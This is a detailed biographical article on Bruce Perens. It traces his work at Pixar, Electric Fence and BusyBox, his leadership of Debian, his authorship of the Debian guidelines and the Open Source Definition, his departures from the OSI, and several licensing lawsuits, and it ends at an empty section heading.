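# Bruce Perens: his career from Pixar and Debian to the Open Source Definition and Post-Open

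## Pixar, early programs and the leadership of Debian, 1981–1997

Bruce Perens (born around 1958) is an American programmer who led the Debian project, a volunteer effort to assemble a complete operating system from free software. In 1998 he wrote the Open Source Definition, the ten-point test for whether a software licence counts as open source, and with the programmer Eric Raymond he founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that applies it. He has since left the OSI twice. IEEE-USA's *Speaker Profile* lists him as chief executive of Post Open, his scheme for making large companies pay the developers whose software they use. Much of the world's software is now distributed under rules he drafted, but he has come to think those rules serve its authors badly.

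### Source code, licences and distributions

Programmers write software as source code, text in a programming language that other programmers can read. A compiler turns it into instructions that a machine runs, and a program is very hard to change with only those instructions. Copyright covers both forms as soon as someone writes the program, and gives the author (often the author's employer) the exclusive right to copy, alter and distribute it. A licence is the owner's permission for others to do some of these things, usually on conditions. Someone who copies the program and breaks the conditions has no permission, and so infringes the copyright.

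Commercial licences of the 1980s mostly let a customer run a program and do little else with it. Richard Stallman, who started the GNU project in 1983 and the Free Software Foundation (FSF) two years later, used licences to give users broader rights. He defined free software as software that everyone may run, study, change and share. "Free" refers to liberty, so a seller may still charge for a copy. Stallman also wanted to stop companies from taking free code, improving it and closing the result, so he used copyleft, a licence condition that requires changed versions, when distributed, to carry the same freedoms. The GNU General Public License (GPL) of 1989 is the best-known copyleft licence. Permissive licences, such as those of the University of California at Berkeley and MIT, omit this condition and require little more than keeping the copyright notice.

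A manufacturer that sells routers containing an altered GPL program must provide the altered source code to its buyers. If the program were under a permissive licence, the manufacturer could keep its changes secret. A firm that alters a GPL program only for use in its own offices does not have to share the source code with anyone, because it has not distributed the program.

Linux, which the Finnish student Linus Torvalds began in 1991, is only a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and shares it among running programs. A usable system also needs an orderly file system and many utilities, a lot of them from the GNU project, according to Debian's FAQ. The makers of a distribution collect these pieces, compile them, put each one in a package and add an installer. Ian Murdock, then an undergraduate at Purdue University, founded Debian in August 1993 to make such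 a distribution without a company behind it. According to the Debian Handbook's *The Debian Project*, he wanted it to be good enough to compete with commercial distributions, and he thought open development with constant peer review would achieve this.

### From New York to Pixar

Between 1981 and 1986, Perens worked at the New York Institute of Technology's Computer Graphics Lab, where he programmed the kernel, or core, of Unix, the operating system on which Linux was later modeled. Several of Pixar's founders had worked at the same lab, including Alvy Ray Smith, who was there from 1975 to 1979. Smith then directed graphics research at Lucasfilm and, with Ed Catmull, negotiated the spin-off of Pixar with money from Steve Jobs, as he records in his *Curriculum Vitæ*.

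Perens joined Pixar in 1987. He described himself as "employee number 62 or so" in *Perens2018*, his 2018 statement as a candidate for the OSI's board. When he joined, a non-compete agreement with Lucasfilm still kept the company from working as an animation studio. He wrote systems software and tools. His two screen credits, for *A Bug's Life* (1998) and *Toy Story 2* (1999), are as a studio tools engineer.

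Accounts differ on whether Perens left Pixar in 1999 or 2000, and his own statement supports either year. He says he spent twelve years at Pixar, which gives 1999 if counted from 1987, and nineteen years in the film industry, which gives 2000 if counted from 1981. The first figure is specific to Pixar, so 1999 is the better guess. Either way, he kept his day job at Pixar throughout his time leading Debian. Debian's 1997 press release *New Computer Operating System Rides Space Shuttle* introduced him as a graphics programmer at Pixar and quoted him calling the operating system a "hobby project".

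### Electric Fence and BusyBox

Perens released his first free program, Electric Fence, from Pixar to a Usenet newsgroup for users of Sun workstations in the late 1980s. The program helps find a kind of error common in C programs. OSADL's *Bruce Perens*, a speaker's biography, gives the year of release as 1987.

A C program requests memory by calling malloc, which returns the address of a block of the requested size. C does not prevent the program from writing past the end of that block. Because an ordinary malloc packs blocks close together, such a write usually corrupts another block's data. The program keeps running until an unrelated routine uses that data and crashes, perhaps minutes later, even though the routine itself has no bug.

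Electric Fence replaces malloc with a version that uses the processor's memory protection. Processors divide memory into pages, commonly of 4,096 bytes, and the operating system can block access to any page. Electric Fence places each block of allocated memory at the end of a page and makes the next page inaccessible. A block of 100 bytes, for example, starts at byte 3,996 of its page and fills the rest. If the program tries to write a 101st byte, the hardware raises a fault and the program stops at the faulty instruction, where a debugger can show the line responsible. Electric Fence can also block access to pages that the program has released, to catch code that keeps using freed memory.

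That 100-byte block now takes up two whole pages of memory, which is tolerable in testing but rarely elsewhere. The method can also miss an overrun of a few bytes when a block has to start at an aligned address, which leaves a small gap before the fence. Sessionize's *Bruce Perens*, another speaker biography, gives Perens's own claim that the program was "the first practical malloc() debugger".

BusyBox came out of Perens's work on Debian in the mid-1990s. People then commonly installed Linux by starting the computer from a floppy disk, which held 1.44 megabytes. The disk had to hold a kernel and enough commands to prepare a hard drive, copy files and repair a broken system. Unix normally keeps each command in a separate executable file, but these files would not all fit on the disk because each had its own overhead and often its own copy of the same supporting routines.

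Perens put many commands into one executable, BusyBox. The installation disk then needs only that file and a set of links to it, named cp, ls, mount and so on. When someone types "cp", the system starts BusyBox and passes it the name, and BusyBox looks the name up in a table and runs the matching function. The commands share one copy of their common code. They have fewer options than the full GNU versions, which hardly matters on an installation disk.

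BusyBox spread in cheap devices with little memory. Perens wrote in 2018 that it is "in your phone, drone, and wireless access point". The claim is best supported for access points, since the widely used router system OpenWrt relies on BusyBox for its basic commands. Alpine Linux, a small distribution popular in cloud computing, does too. The claim about phones is more doubtful, because Android has shipped a rival called Toybox since 2015. The biography that DebConf, Debian's annual conference, published for his 2020 talk credits him with creating embedded Linux by way of BusyBox. That is too much to credit to one program, and a community of other developers has long since taken over and enlarged it. BusyBox later became the subject of several lawsuits over its GPL licence.

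### How Perens came to lead Debian

Perens, a radio amateur, found Debian while planning a CD called "Linux for Hams" with all the Linux software a radio operator might want. According to the project's official history (Debian, 2025), Debian's core needed so much work that he put the CD aside and worked on the core instead. He and Murdock organised the first set of installation scripts, which led to the Debian Rescue Floppy.

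Murdock was running out of time for Debian because of his classes and a university job. In *My role in the Project*, which Debian's list of its 1996 announcements dates to 4 March 1996, he stepped down and, without a vote, gave Perens the authority to make final decisions. The message also announced that Perens would delegate authority to "middle managers", including Ian Jackson. The official history starts Perens's term in April. Murdock later called him "the natural choice", since Perens had maintained the base system for nearly a year and had been picking up the work Murdock could no longer do.

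The FSF had paid for Murdock's work for a year, and at the end of April 1996 it announced that it no longer sponsored Debian. In *Debian and FSF*, Perens told the developers that they shared the foundation's politics but had disagreed with its technical direction. He said the FSF was welcome to take part on the same footing as everyone else.

### Dividing the core system

Perens's largest claim about these years is that he was the first to spread Debian's base system among developers in different places. The base system is the small set of packages that a machine needs before it can do anything else. According to the 2020 biography, Murdock had maintained all of it alone, and Perens divided it among others "when nobody knew that would work".

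The older records support a narrower version. According to the official history, every Debian package already had a developer clearly responsible for it by March 1995, a year before Perens took over. Murdock wrote in his handover message that Perens had been looking after the base system since the summer of 1995. So Perens did not invent the practice of giving each package its own maintainer, and he was apparently the last person to maintain the base system alone. He can fairly claim the decision to break up the base system, the one part that a single person still maintained. That took some nerve, since a mistake in the base system can leave a machine unable to start.

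The arrangement worked partly because of dpkg, the installation program Jackson had built. Each Debian package lists the other packages it needs and those it cannot coexist with, and dpkg checks these lists. As long as the lists were accurate, a maintainer in one country could release a new version of a shell without first consulting the maintainer of the start-up scripts in another.

Debian grew fast under this system. Version 1.1, released in June 1996, had 474 packages. Version 1.3 came out a year later with 974 packages and 200 developers, up from about 60 developers when Perens took over. In *My platform for the project leader election* (1997), Perens wrote that membership had "more than doubled" under him, but by the official counts it had more than tripled. He named the releases after characters in *Toy Story*, a practice Debian has kept.

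### The Shuttle flights

Perens also listed Debian's two flights on the Space Shuttle among his achievements, and in 2018 he wrote that "we succeeded in getting the Debian system" aboard. Sebastian Kuzminsky, a student engineer at the University of Colorado at Boulder, described the first flight in detail. A 486 computer running a customised Debian 1.2 from a 40-megabyte solid-state disk controlled a plant-growth chamber on the shuttle Columbia. The shuttle took off on 4 April 1997, but a failing fuel cell brought it home after less than four days of a planned sixteen, and the scientists counted the experiment as a complete loss. The same payload flew again in July, as Debian (1997) had announced.

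It is unclear whether the Debian project itself got Debian into orbit. In *Linux Out of the Real World*, Kuzminsky explains that his team had flown a DOS version the year before, found the software hard to debug and extend, and moved to Linux because its tools made programmers' lives nicer. He mentions no approach from the Debian project. The flights show that outsiders with a demanding job trusted the system, which is arguably better evidence of its quality than a campaign by its leader would have been.

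### A president and a board

Debian had 200 people but very little formal structure, and it could not easily take donations because it had no legal existence. Perens led the effort to create Software in the Public Interest (SPI), a non-profit corporation that could hold money and property for the project. He incorporated it in June 1997 with Murdock and Tim Sailer, according to a 1998 SPI statement that the Linux Documentation Project preserves. SPI soon took on free software projects outside Debian.

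The developers had elected a board of eight some months earlier. In *Debian Board of Directors Elected*, Perens welcomed the result because it ended his "often quite awkward" position as the only person with real authority. He wanted a leadership that could survive the departure of any one member. But the new structure looked much like a company's. Debian's *Board of Directors elected* (1997) already refers to him as "President", and by March a senior vice president for administration and a vice president of engineering reported to him (Debian, *Leadership Changes for the Debian Project*, 1997).

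Many volunteers disliked it. In *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* (2007), the management scholars O'Mahony and Ferraro call Perens the one "autocratic leader" in Debian's history to that point, though they identify him only as the project's second leader. They quote him as saying that the project leader of those years was "essentially dictator", because no formal structure existed. In their account, he took a title that implied powers nobody had agreed to give him, then proposed the board partly to repair his legitimacy. Their evidence for this period is thinner than for later ones. They rate it "medium", and the 17,000 mailing-list messages they analysed start in 1998, after his term.

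The Debian handbook, in the text that Weblate hosts for its translators, describes Perens as very controversial for his "dynamic and authoritarian methods", but also says Debian is indebted to him for editing the Debian Free Software Guidelines, its 1997 test for licences. Wichert Akkerman, who became leader in 1999, promised to be less "dictating and vocal" than Perens and less silent than Jackson. He wrote in *Wichert Akkerman's Leadership Platform* that both had done a good job, but that Debian had grown too big for Perens's style. That seems about right, because a leader who settles things himself is much more useful to 60 people whose founder has just left than to several hundred who each run their own part of the system.

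### The end of his leadership

In October 1997 Perens expected to stay with Debian. Jackson was running against him in the project's first leadership election, and in *I'm staying with the project, don't worry!*, Perens (1997) called Jackson worthy of respect and looked forward to "kicking his butt". In his platform the next month, Perens promised to leave power with the developers and to have SPI's board act as trustees of its property, with no say over the project itself. Jackson wanted the developers to vote directly on major political decisions. In his reply to Jackson's manifesto (1997), Perens pointed out that they had already ratified the Social Contract, Debian's statement of its commitments, by direct vote.

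Sailer (1997), in *Re: Election*, told the developers that voting would run from 1 to 7 December, with cryptographically signed ballots. The vote was never held, because a number of developers persuaded Perens that it was time for a change and he withdrew, so Jackson won by default. Perens, in *Ian Jackson is the next Debian Project Leader*, gave his successor "unconditional support". O'Mahony and Ferraro call this a "recall", and their quotation marks are needed because Debian then had no procedure for removing a leader. That procedure came with the constitution, which Jackson, in *Ian Jackson*, says he wrote during his year in office. The constitution lets the developers appoint or recall the leader and override any decision the leader makes.

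Perens remained president of SPI for 1998 at the unanimous request of its board, and planned to handle Debian's relations with the outside world, as he reported in *Debian Sponsor Elects New Director*. On 18 March 1998, however, he told Debian's users in *I am leaving Debian* (1998) that his mission to bring free software "to the masses" no longer fitted the project and that he ought to work with a more mainstream distribution. He still meant to stay at SPI and turn it towards free software in general. By August he had left SPI as well, along with Murdock and Sailer, and Debian's *New SPI Officers Chosen* (1998) named Jackson as SPI's new president.

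## The Open Source Definition and the first departure from the OSI, 1997–1999

### A social contract for Debian

In 1997, while Perens led Debian, the Debian developer Ean Schuessler argued by e-mail with Donnie Barnes of Red Hat, which sold a rival Linux distribution. Schuessler complained that Red Hat had never set out its "social contract" with the programmers whose work it sold. Perens received copies of the exchange and realised that Debian had no such statement either.

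Early in June he sent a draft to debian-private, the developers' closed mailing list. The developers argued over it for most of the month while he edited, then voted to adopt it. Debian's 4 July announcement, signed by Perens, credits Schuessler with the idea, Perens with the draft, and the developers with refining and approving it. Debian (1997) gives much the same account in a note attached to the contract.

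It is hard to tell how much the developers changed the draft, since they argued in private. In *The Open Source Definition*, a chapter in a book of essays by leading open source figures, Perens (1999) says that many developers suggested criticisms and improvements, which he incorporated. He calls himself the "primary author", which seems fair.

The Debian Social Contract contains five promises. Debian will remain entirely free software. It will release its own new components as free software and send bug fixes back to the original authors. It will keep its bug reports public. It will put its users and the free software community first, and will let companies combine Debian with commercial programs without paying a fee. Finally, as a concession to users who need software that fails Debian's standards, it will carry such programs in separate areas of its archive, "contrib" and "non-free", but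 count neither as part of the system.

Perens hoped that other distributions would publish contracts of their own. In November 1997, he reported in *Linux Distributions and The Free Software Community* that none had, and urged their users to ask for one in writing.

### The ten guidelines

To keep its promise to stay free, Debian needed a test of what counted as free. Several licences of the time were described as free, and Debian had trouble deciding which ones were. The second half of the contract, the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG), sets out the test in ten points. A developer checks a program's licence against them, and the program goes into Debian only if the licence meets all ten.

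Points 1 to 3 secure the basic rights. Anyone may sell or give away the program as part of a larger collection without paying a royalty. The program must come with source code. People may change it and distribute the result under the original terms. The licence must allow distribution under those terms but need not require it, so both copyleft licences such as the GPL and permissive ones such as Berkeley's qualify. The phrase about a larger collection accommodates the Artistic License, written for the programming language Perl, which prohibits selling a program by itself but allows selling it in a bundle. Perens later pointed out that a seller could get round the ban by adding a five-line program to the disk.

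Point 4 addresses some authors' fear that they would be blamed if others spoiled their code. A licence may forbid people to distribute altered source code, provided that it lets them distribute patches, which are files of changes that a computer applies to the original when it builds the program. It may also require altered versions to carry a new name. The text describes this as a compromise and discourages authors from using it.

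Points 5 and 6 rule out discrimination against people, groups and fields of activity. Perens gives the example of a Berkeley licence that barred the South African police from using an electronic design program. He thought the sentiment laudable under apartheid, but the ban remained after apartheid ended, and everyone who built on the code had to pass the ban on. He thinks an abortion clinic and an anti-abortion organisation should have the same right to use a program, and that people should settle their political arguments in Congress.

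Under points 7 and 8, each new recipient of a program gets the rights attached to it without signing anything, and keeps them after taking the program out of Debian. Without these points, an author could give permission to Debian alone, and a company that built a product from Debian's packages would have no rights in them.

Point 9 bars a licence from restricting unrelated software. The licence for one version of Ghostscript, a program for displaying and printing documents, fails because it allowed distribution only on disks that held nothing but free software. The GPL passes because its conditions cover programs that incorporate GPL code, not programs that merely share a disk with it. Point 10 lists the GPL, Berkeley and Artistic licences as examples that pass.

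There is some dispute over how much of this came from Stallman. Perens has said that he did not know the Free Software Foundation's list of freedoms when he wrote the guidelines, although the foundation had printed a version in 1986. Perens (2017), recalling events twenty years later in *Which is Free, Which is Open Source, is there any difference?*, adds that Stallman personally approved the guidelines as "a good definition of Free Software". But in 1999 he wrote that the Open Source Definition could count as a derivative of Stallman's work. Both can be true, since Perens knew the GPL well and could have absorbed Stallman's ideas from it without knowing the list.

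### February 1998

In January 1998 Netscape, which was losing ground to Microsoft in web browsers, announced that it would release its browser's source code. Its managers admired *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Eric Raymond's essay on how volunteers build software, and asked him to advise them on a licence. According to Perens, Raymond insisted that the licence had to meet Debian's guidelines for anyone to take it seriously as free software.

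Raymond was in California for this work when Christine Peterson thought of a new name for free software. She ran the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology and AI think tank that saw free software as a way to improve computer security. In *How I coined the term 'open source'*, she explains that newcomers kept thinking "free" referred to price. She had no political objection to the old term. A friend in public relations told her "open" was overused, and she agreed, but she had nothing better.

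Peterson had little standing among programmers, so she left the introduction to Todd Anderson, a Linux programmer who liked the term. At a strategy meeting at VA Research, a company that sold Linux computers, Anderson simply used it while discussing something else. A few minutes later another person used it too, apparently without noticing. When the group turned to terminology near the end, Anderson and Raymond backed "open source" and nobody objected. Terminology takes up only about a tenth of Peterson's notes.

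Perens was not at the meeting, and neither Peterson nor Red Hat (2018) lists him among those present. Peterson dates the meeting to 5 February, and Red Hat to 3 February. Red Hat also lists Michael Tiemann as present, while Peterson puts him at a different meeting, on 2 February. Her account is probably more reliable because it draws on notes. The phrase "open source" was not entirely new. Readers of Peterson's account pointed out that Caldera, a software company, had announced an "open source code model" for its DOS operating system in 1996. This contradicts her belief that nobody had confirmed an earlier use in software, but it does not undermine her claim to have named the movement.

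Raymond, who thought the DFSG was the right document to define the new term if Debian's name was removed, recruited Perens within days, and Perens edited it. On 9 February Perens announced the Open Source Definition (OSD) on Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers. By the end of the month Netscape and the technical publisher O'Reilly were using the term.

Perens also arranged for SPI, Debian's non-profit, to apply for a certification mark on "open source". A certification mark is a trademark that other people may put on their products if the products meet a standard. About a month later he decided that SPI should not hold the mark and transferred it to Raymond. The two then founded the OSI to run the campaign and manage the mark.

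### From guidelines to definition

Perens's editing left most of the DFSG unchanged. The table compares the DFSG with version 1.0 of the OSD, as he printed it in 1999, and with the text the OSI uses now.

| Point | Change from the DFSG to OSD 1.0 | Later revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Free redistribution | Drops the mention of Debian | Minor wording |
| 2. Source code | Adds rules on how to supply source code and in what form | Permits a reasonable copying charge, but prefers a free download |
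| 3. Derived works | None | None |
| 4. Integrity of the author's source code | Drops the remark that this is a compromise | None of substance |
| 5–7. Persons, fields of endeavour, distribution of the licence | None | None of substance |
| 8. Licence not specific to Debian | Becomes "not specific to a product" | None of substance |
| 9. Other software | Says "open-source software" where the DFSG has "free software" | Title changes from "contaminate" to "restrict" |
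| 10. Example licences | Adds the X Consortium and Mozilla licences | A rule on technology replaces the list |

The additions to point 2 are the only substantive change. Under the DFSG, an author could scramble the source code, for example by replacing every meaningful name with a random string, and still claim to have supplied it. The OSD requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify, and doesn't accept deliberately obfuscated code or the output of intermediate tools. If a product ships without source code, people must be able to download it free of charge.

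The text was also still unsettled, despite its version number. Netscape had not finished the Mozilla licence on 9 February 1998, so someone must have added it to point 10 after the launch. Perens soon regretted including that point's list of example licences, because a change to any of them could force a revision of the whole definition. Debian still has the list, but the OSI later replaced it with a rule that no condition may depend on a particular technology or style of interface. A licence that takes effect only when the user clicks "I agree" breaks this rule, because a user cannot click on a printed copy.

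Debian's developers also tried to rewrite their own version. In January, Benham (1999) told them in *DFSG v2 Draft #5* that a formal proposal was close, but the project never adopted one.

A licence that lets anyone copy, study, change and share a program for research but forbids commercial use does not meet the Open Source Definition, even if the program comes with full source code and the licence applies to every recipient automatically. Under point 6, a licence may not stop people from using the program in a specific field, such as business. The permission for research does not help, because a licence must meet every point. If the licence also prohibited a Linux company from selling the program on a disk with others, it would fail point 1 too.

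Perens advised authors who wanted money from businesses to use dual licensing, offering the same program under two licences. Companies could use it free under the GPL or, if they disliked the GPL's conditions, buy a commercial licence. Long before he proposed Post-Open, he told authors who wanted every user to pay that "perhaps Open Source isn't for you".

### Approval without a trademark

No law obliges anyone to use "open source" as Perens defined it. The certification mark was meant to change that by letting its owner sue people who misused the term. Perens wrote that he had registered the mark, but it never got beyond an application. The OSI gave it up in June 1999 after concluding that the phrase was too descriptive to register.

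The OSI still had its list of approved licences. Anyone seeking approval submits a licence, people discuss it on a public mailing list, and the board votes on whether it meets the definition. A company's lawyers can then clear a familiar licence once and accept every program that uses it, and developers have a reason to avoid programs whose licences are not on the list. This works only as long as people choose to respect the list. Perens argued in 2017 that Debian need not defer to the OSI, because the OSI uses Debian's guidelines.

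Programmers could put pressure on a company even before the approval system had matured. KDE, the first attempt at a free graphical desktop for Linux, depended on Qt, a library of graphical components from Troll Tech. Qt's licence prohibited changes to the library, and developers had to pay $1,500 to use it outside the standard Linux display system. KDE's developers called their programs open source. Perens and others replied that KDE's code was only the open source part of programs that were not open source as a whole, since none of them ran without Qt. One group of programmers started a rival desktop, GNOME, and another began Harmony, a free replacement for Qt.

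Troll Tech gave in and sent Perens its new licence in confidence for him to check. He announced it on a KDE mailing list eight hours early, which he called "an embarrassing feat of self-deception". He credits the change to the community's enthusiasm for the OSD, but his own account suggests that competition mattered at least as much, because Troll Tech acted when GNOME was winning praise and Harmony was nearly usable. Troll Tech also exploited a loophole in point 4 of the OSD to put patches under different terms from the rest of the code. Perens wanted to close the loophole while keeping Qt within the definition.

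### Has a court enforced the definition?

Perens now claims that the OSD has legal force, beyond its authority as custom. His Sessionize biography says that it is "now case law" and that a US court has enforced it. The case, *Neo4j v. PureThink*, does not support his claim.

In May 2018 the database company Neo4j began to release its Enterprise Edition under the Affero GPL (AGPL), a version of the GPL for software that people use over a network. Neo4j added a restriction called the Commons Clause, which withholds the right to sell the software. But a section of the AGPL allows anyone who receives a program with a "further restriction" to remove that restriction. John Mark Suhy, a former business partner of Neo4j, relied on that section. He and his companies promoted a version without the Commons Clause, called ONgDB, as "free and open source". Neo4j sued them over its trademark and for false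 advertising.

The trial court held that they had no right to remove the clause and that their advertising was therefore false. It ordered them to stop while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that order in *Neo4j, Inc. v. Purethink, LLC* (2022), reasoning that the AGPL lets people remove restrictions added by a later distributor but not those of the original licensor.

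The Open Source Initiative's *Court affirms it's false advertising to claim software is Open Source* treats this as confirmation that "open source" is a term of art for software under a certain type of licence. Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licences, rejected that reading in *The Open Source Initiative Did Not Win Neo4j v. PureThink* (2022). He points out that neither court mentioned the OSI or its list of licences. Both sides had agreed that the truth of the advertising depended on whether the defendants could remove the Commons Clause, so the judges never had to decide what "open source" means. The trial court described the AGPL with the Commons Clause as "an open source license", although the OSD implies that it is not one. The appeals court marked its decision as not precedent.

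Mitchell has the stronger argument, because the court did not decide whether the Commons Clause is open source. The OSI can fairly say that nobody in the case argued that it was, and Kühn (2022), in *An Erroneous Preliminary Injunction Granted in Neo4j v. PureThink*, agrees that Neo4j itself admitted it was not. Kühn, who helped to write the AGPL, adds that the order bound only the defendants, and he thinks the court misread the licence. The OSI shared some of his unease. Its *User beware* reports concern in the community about the part of the ruling that kept the restriction in place.

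In July 2024 the trial court ordered the defendants to pay $597,000 in damages, and they appealed. According to the Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7* (2025), the appeal focuses on the right to remove added restrictions. A ruling on that right would matter a good deal to users of GPL-family licenses, but it need not involve the OSD. So far, Perens can claim from the case only that a company can get into legal trouble for calling software open source when it has no right to offer it on those terms.

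### Leaving the OSI

Perens left the OSI on 17 February 1999, about a year after helping to start it. He explained his decision to Debian's developers and the press in *It's Time to Talk about Free Software Again* (1999). He credited Raymond with getting the world's attention through the campaign, but wrote that it was now time to teach people about free software, because the new term had "de-emphasized the importance of the freedoms involved".

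Perens also complained that open source had unfairly overshadowed the Free Software Foundation, and said he had failed to prevent a split between the two camps. To him, Raymond seemed to be "losing his free software focus". He called abuses of the certification mark "unconscionable" but gave no example, so the charge cannot be assessed. He took all the blame for a year-long dispute between SPI and the OSI over the mark. He still believed in the definition and promised to keep promoting software that met it, independently of the OSI.

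Salon (1999) reported that the news shocked Slashdot's readers. In his chapter on the definition, dated the month before, Perens had predicted that open source would win and had given no hint that he might leave. When a developer on Debian's mailing list welcomed him back, Perens attributed his departure to "a parting of the ways with Eric" that he said was bound to happen.

Raymond supported the new term for practical reasons. He believed that Stallman's talk of freedom put off conservative business people, and that this held Linux back in companies while it flourished in research. He saw the change of name as a marketing campaign, although he avoided the word "marketing" among programmers who disliked it. A commenter on Peterson's account, evidently Raymond, praises "open source" as "ideologically neutral" and easily understood. For Raymond, then, a large part of the term's appeal was that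 it did not mention freedom. Perens had joined a campaign designed to play down freedom, and his complaint a year later was partly that it had succeeded in doing so.

Stallman objected that the campaign was writing him and his foundation "out of history". He has argued ever since that "free software" and "open source" stand for different values, even where they cover the same programs. If a company offered a proprietary program that was faster and more reliable than any free one, someone who supports open source for its practical results would have good reason to switch. Stallman would refuse, because he thinks it is wrong for a program's owner to have power over its users.

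Perens held that free software and open source were "just two words for the same thing", and that Raymond and Stallman were marketing one idea by different methods. He also admitted that he had probably made matters worse by setting the two men against each other in debates at Linux trade shows. His view holds up well for licences, since the OSI and the foundation accept nearly the same ones, but less well for motives. His own resignation is evidence against it, because he would have had much less reason to go back to the old name if the two names had meant the same thing to people.

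## Advocacy, the second departure and the dispute over open source AI, 1999–2026

### Selling open source to business

Perens had left the OSI to talk about freedom, but for the next few years his audience was mostly companies. After Pixar he ran Linux Capital Group, which invested in young Linux businesses. Its main investment was Progeny Linux Systems, headed by Debian's founder, Ian Murdock. Perens closed Linux Capital Group in 2000, when the technology boom ended.

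Hewlett-Packard (HP) hired him that December as its senior strategist for Linux and open source. According to CRN's *Open-Source Evangelist Will Work For Free Software, But Not For Free*, a 2003 Associated Press profile, it helped that he could explain to executives how open source might earn HP billions in consulting fees. But HP also sold PCs with Microsoft Windows. In May 2001 Perens joined other activists in calling Microsoft a "motor of incompatibility" that pushed customers into regular, expensive upgrades. After HP bought Compaq, a large maker of Windows PCs, in 2002, it had even more to lose from a quarrel with Microsoft.

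That July, Perens threatened to show an open source conference how to break the copy protection on DVDs, a crime that carried jail time and a $500,000 fine. He backed down only when his manager, Martin Fink, went on stage before him and asked him not to. His job at HP ended a month later. The profile describes this as a firing and Fink called it a "mutual separation," but the two accounts largely agree on the reason. Perens recalled people calling his boss every week to ask, "What is Bruce doing to us now?", and Fink said that a corporation does not exist to take on causes.

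Perens made his best argument for businesses in a 2004 paper, *The Emerging Economic Paradigm of Open Source*. Raymond had explained open source mainly by programmers' motives and spare time, but Perens asked why a company would pay for it. He divided a company's software into the kind that sets it apart from its rivals and the kind that doesn't. Amazon's customers notice its book recommendations, so Amazon should keep that code to itself. They don't notice its web server, and rivals have equally good ones, so Amazon loses nothing by sharing the work on it.

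Suppose ten retailers each spend $100,000 a year on similar server software. If they maintain one version together, each can pay a fraction of that. But any one of them saves even more by letting the other nine pay. Copyleft does not prevent this, because it does not oblige anyone to contribute. Perens later designed Post-Open to address this problem.

Perens started UserLinux in late 2003 to put the theory into practice. It would have given businesses a free system based on Debian, with certification and paid support from competing firms, but it never shipped any software and was defunct by 2006. Ubuntu had appeared in October 2004 with much the same aims and the same Debian base, and its sponsor, Canonical, paid developers to work on it. Debian's release schedule probably hurt UserLinux too. Debian published no new stable version between July 2002 and June 2005, so UserLinux had only an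 ageing base to build on, while Ubuntu took newer packages from Debian's development branch.

Perens also advised governments, notably Norway's, and represented open source at a United Nations summit in 2005. In amateur radio, he founded a group that lobbied successfully to remove the Morse code test from the international treaty on licensing. He started Codec2, an open source program for sending speech over very narrow radio channels.

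### Three disputes over licences

Bob Jacobsen, a physicist, wrote free software for controlling model railways. Matthew Katzer, who sold a competing product, demanded patent fees from him and copied files from Jacobsen's program without the credits that its licence required. Jacobsen sued in 2006. His lawyer, Victoria Hall, worked without charge, but according to Datamation the court ordered him to pay $14,486.68 and $16,976.25 for two of Katzer's lawyers before it decided the case. Katzer had used California's law against SLAPPs, "strategic lawsuits against public participation", which people bring to silence critics by making them pay for a defence. The law lets defendants have such claims dismissed early and recover their legal costs.

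*Jacobsen v. Katzer* turned on whether someone who breaks an open source licence infringes copyright or only breaches a contract. A contract claim is worth little when the software costs nothing. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that the licence's terms were conditions on the permission to copy, so breaking them could be infringement. Perens served as an expert witness, and his 2009 report explained to the court how open source developers work and why their software matters. Because the report came after the 2008 ruling, it could have influenced only the later stages, such as the argument over what Jacobsen had lost. Katzer agreed to pay $100,000 in a 2010 settlement, though jammag's Slashdot summary, *Delicious Details of Open Source Court Victory*, describes the money as an award from a judge who sided with Jacobsen.

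Perens criticized the lawsuits over BusyBox, the program he had written for Debian's installation disk. From 2007 the Software Freedom Law Center sued companies that shipped BusyBox without its source code, on behalf of two later developers, Erik Andersen and Rob Landley. In December 2009 it sued fourteen companies at once, including Best Buy and Samsung. Perens published a statement that month complaining that nobody had consulted him, that the version named in the suits contained much of his own and other people's work, and that later developers had removed some of the original copyright notices. He did not object to enforcing the GPL. Landley maintained that none of Perens's code was left. If so, Perens had no copyright to enforce in the current program, but no court ruled on his share.

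In the third dispute Perens was the defendant. Open Source Security (OSS) sells Grsecurity, a set of patches that make the Linux kernel harder to attack. The kernel is licensed under version 2 of the GPL, which lets anyone who receives a copy pass it on. OSS's customer agreement let it deny future versions to anyone who did so. In June 2017 Perens warned on his blog that this broke the GPL and that customers shared the legal risk.

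Perens argues that the patches are a derivative of the kernel, since they consist of changes to it and are useless without it. They therefore fall under the GPL, which forbids a distributor to impose "further restrictions" on the rights it grants. In his view, the threat to end security updates is such a restriction, because a customer who knows that sharing the patches will trigger it is not really free to share them. By imposing it, he argues, OSS loses its permission to distribute work based on the kernel, and a customer who helps may be liable as well. OSS could reply that the GPL covers only the copy a customer already has and gives nobody a right to the next version. This is a serious answer, because the GPL does not oblige a company to keep anyone as a customer.

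OSS and its chief executive, Bradley Spengler, sued Perens for defamation, seeking $3 million by Perens's account in Slashdot's *EFF Defends Bruce Perens Victory Against 'Open Source Security' in Appeals Court*. *Open Source Security, Inc. v. Perens* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2017) records that the trial judge dismissed the complaint in December 2017 but gave the plaintiffs until 18 January to amend it. She treated the blog post as an opinion, which the law protects. In *Bruce Perens Wins Victory for Free Speech*, Perens's lawyer Meeker (2020) says the outcome upheld the right to comment publicly on licensing without facing meritless lawsuits.

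The court later awarded Perens about $260,000 under the same law that had cost Jacobsen $31,000. Perens wrote on his website that his defence had cost "well" over half a million dollars. OSS appealed twice, and Perens's *Status of Open Source Security Inc. / Bradley Spengler v. Bruce Perens* explains that the company bought a $300,000 bond so that it would not have to pay in the meantime. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in February 2020. The Register (2020) reported that both sides agreed the following month to split the bond between Perens's lawyers. The firm O'Melveny & Myers got about $264,500, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had handled part of the appeal, got about $35,500, and Perens got nothing.

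Perens said he had won "on all counts" in *Open Source Security, Inc. and Bradley Spengler v. Bruce Perens*. He won the right to make his argument about the GPL, but no court decided whether the argument was correct. When a reader on Slashdot (2020) asked about this, he replied that it was a defamation case, so its findings would concern defamation.

### The Cryptographic Autonomy License

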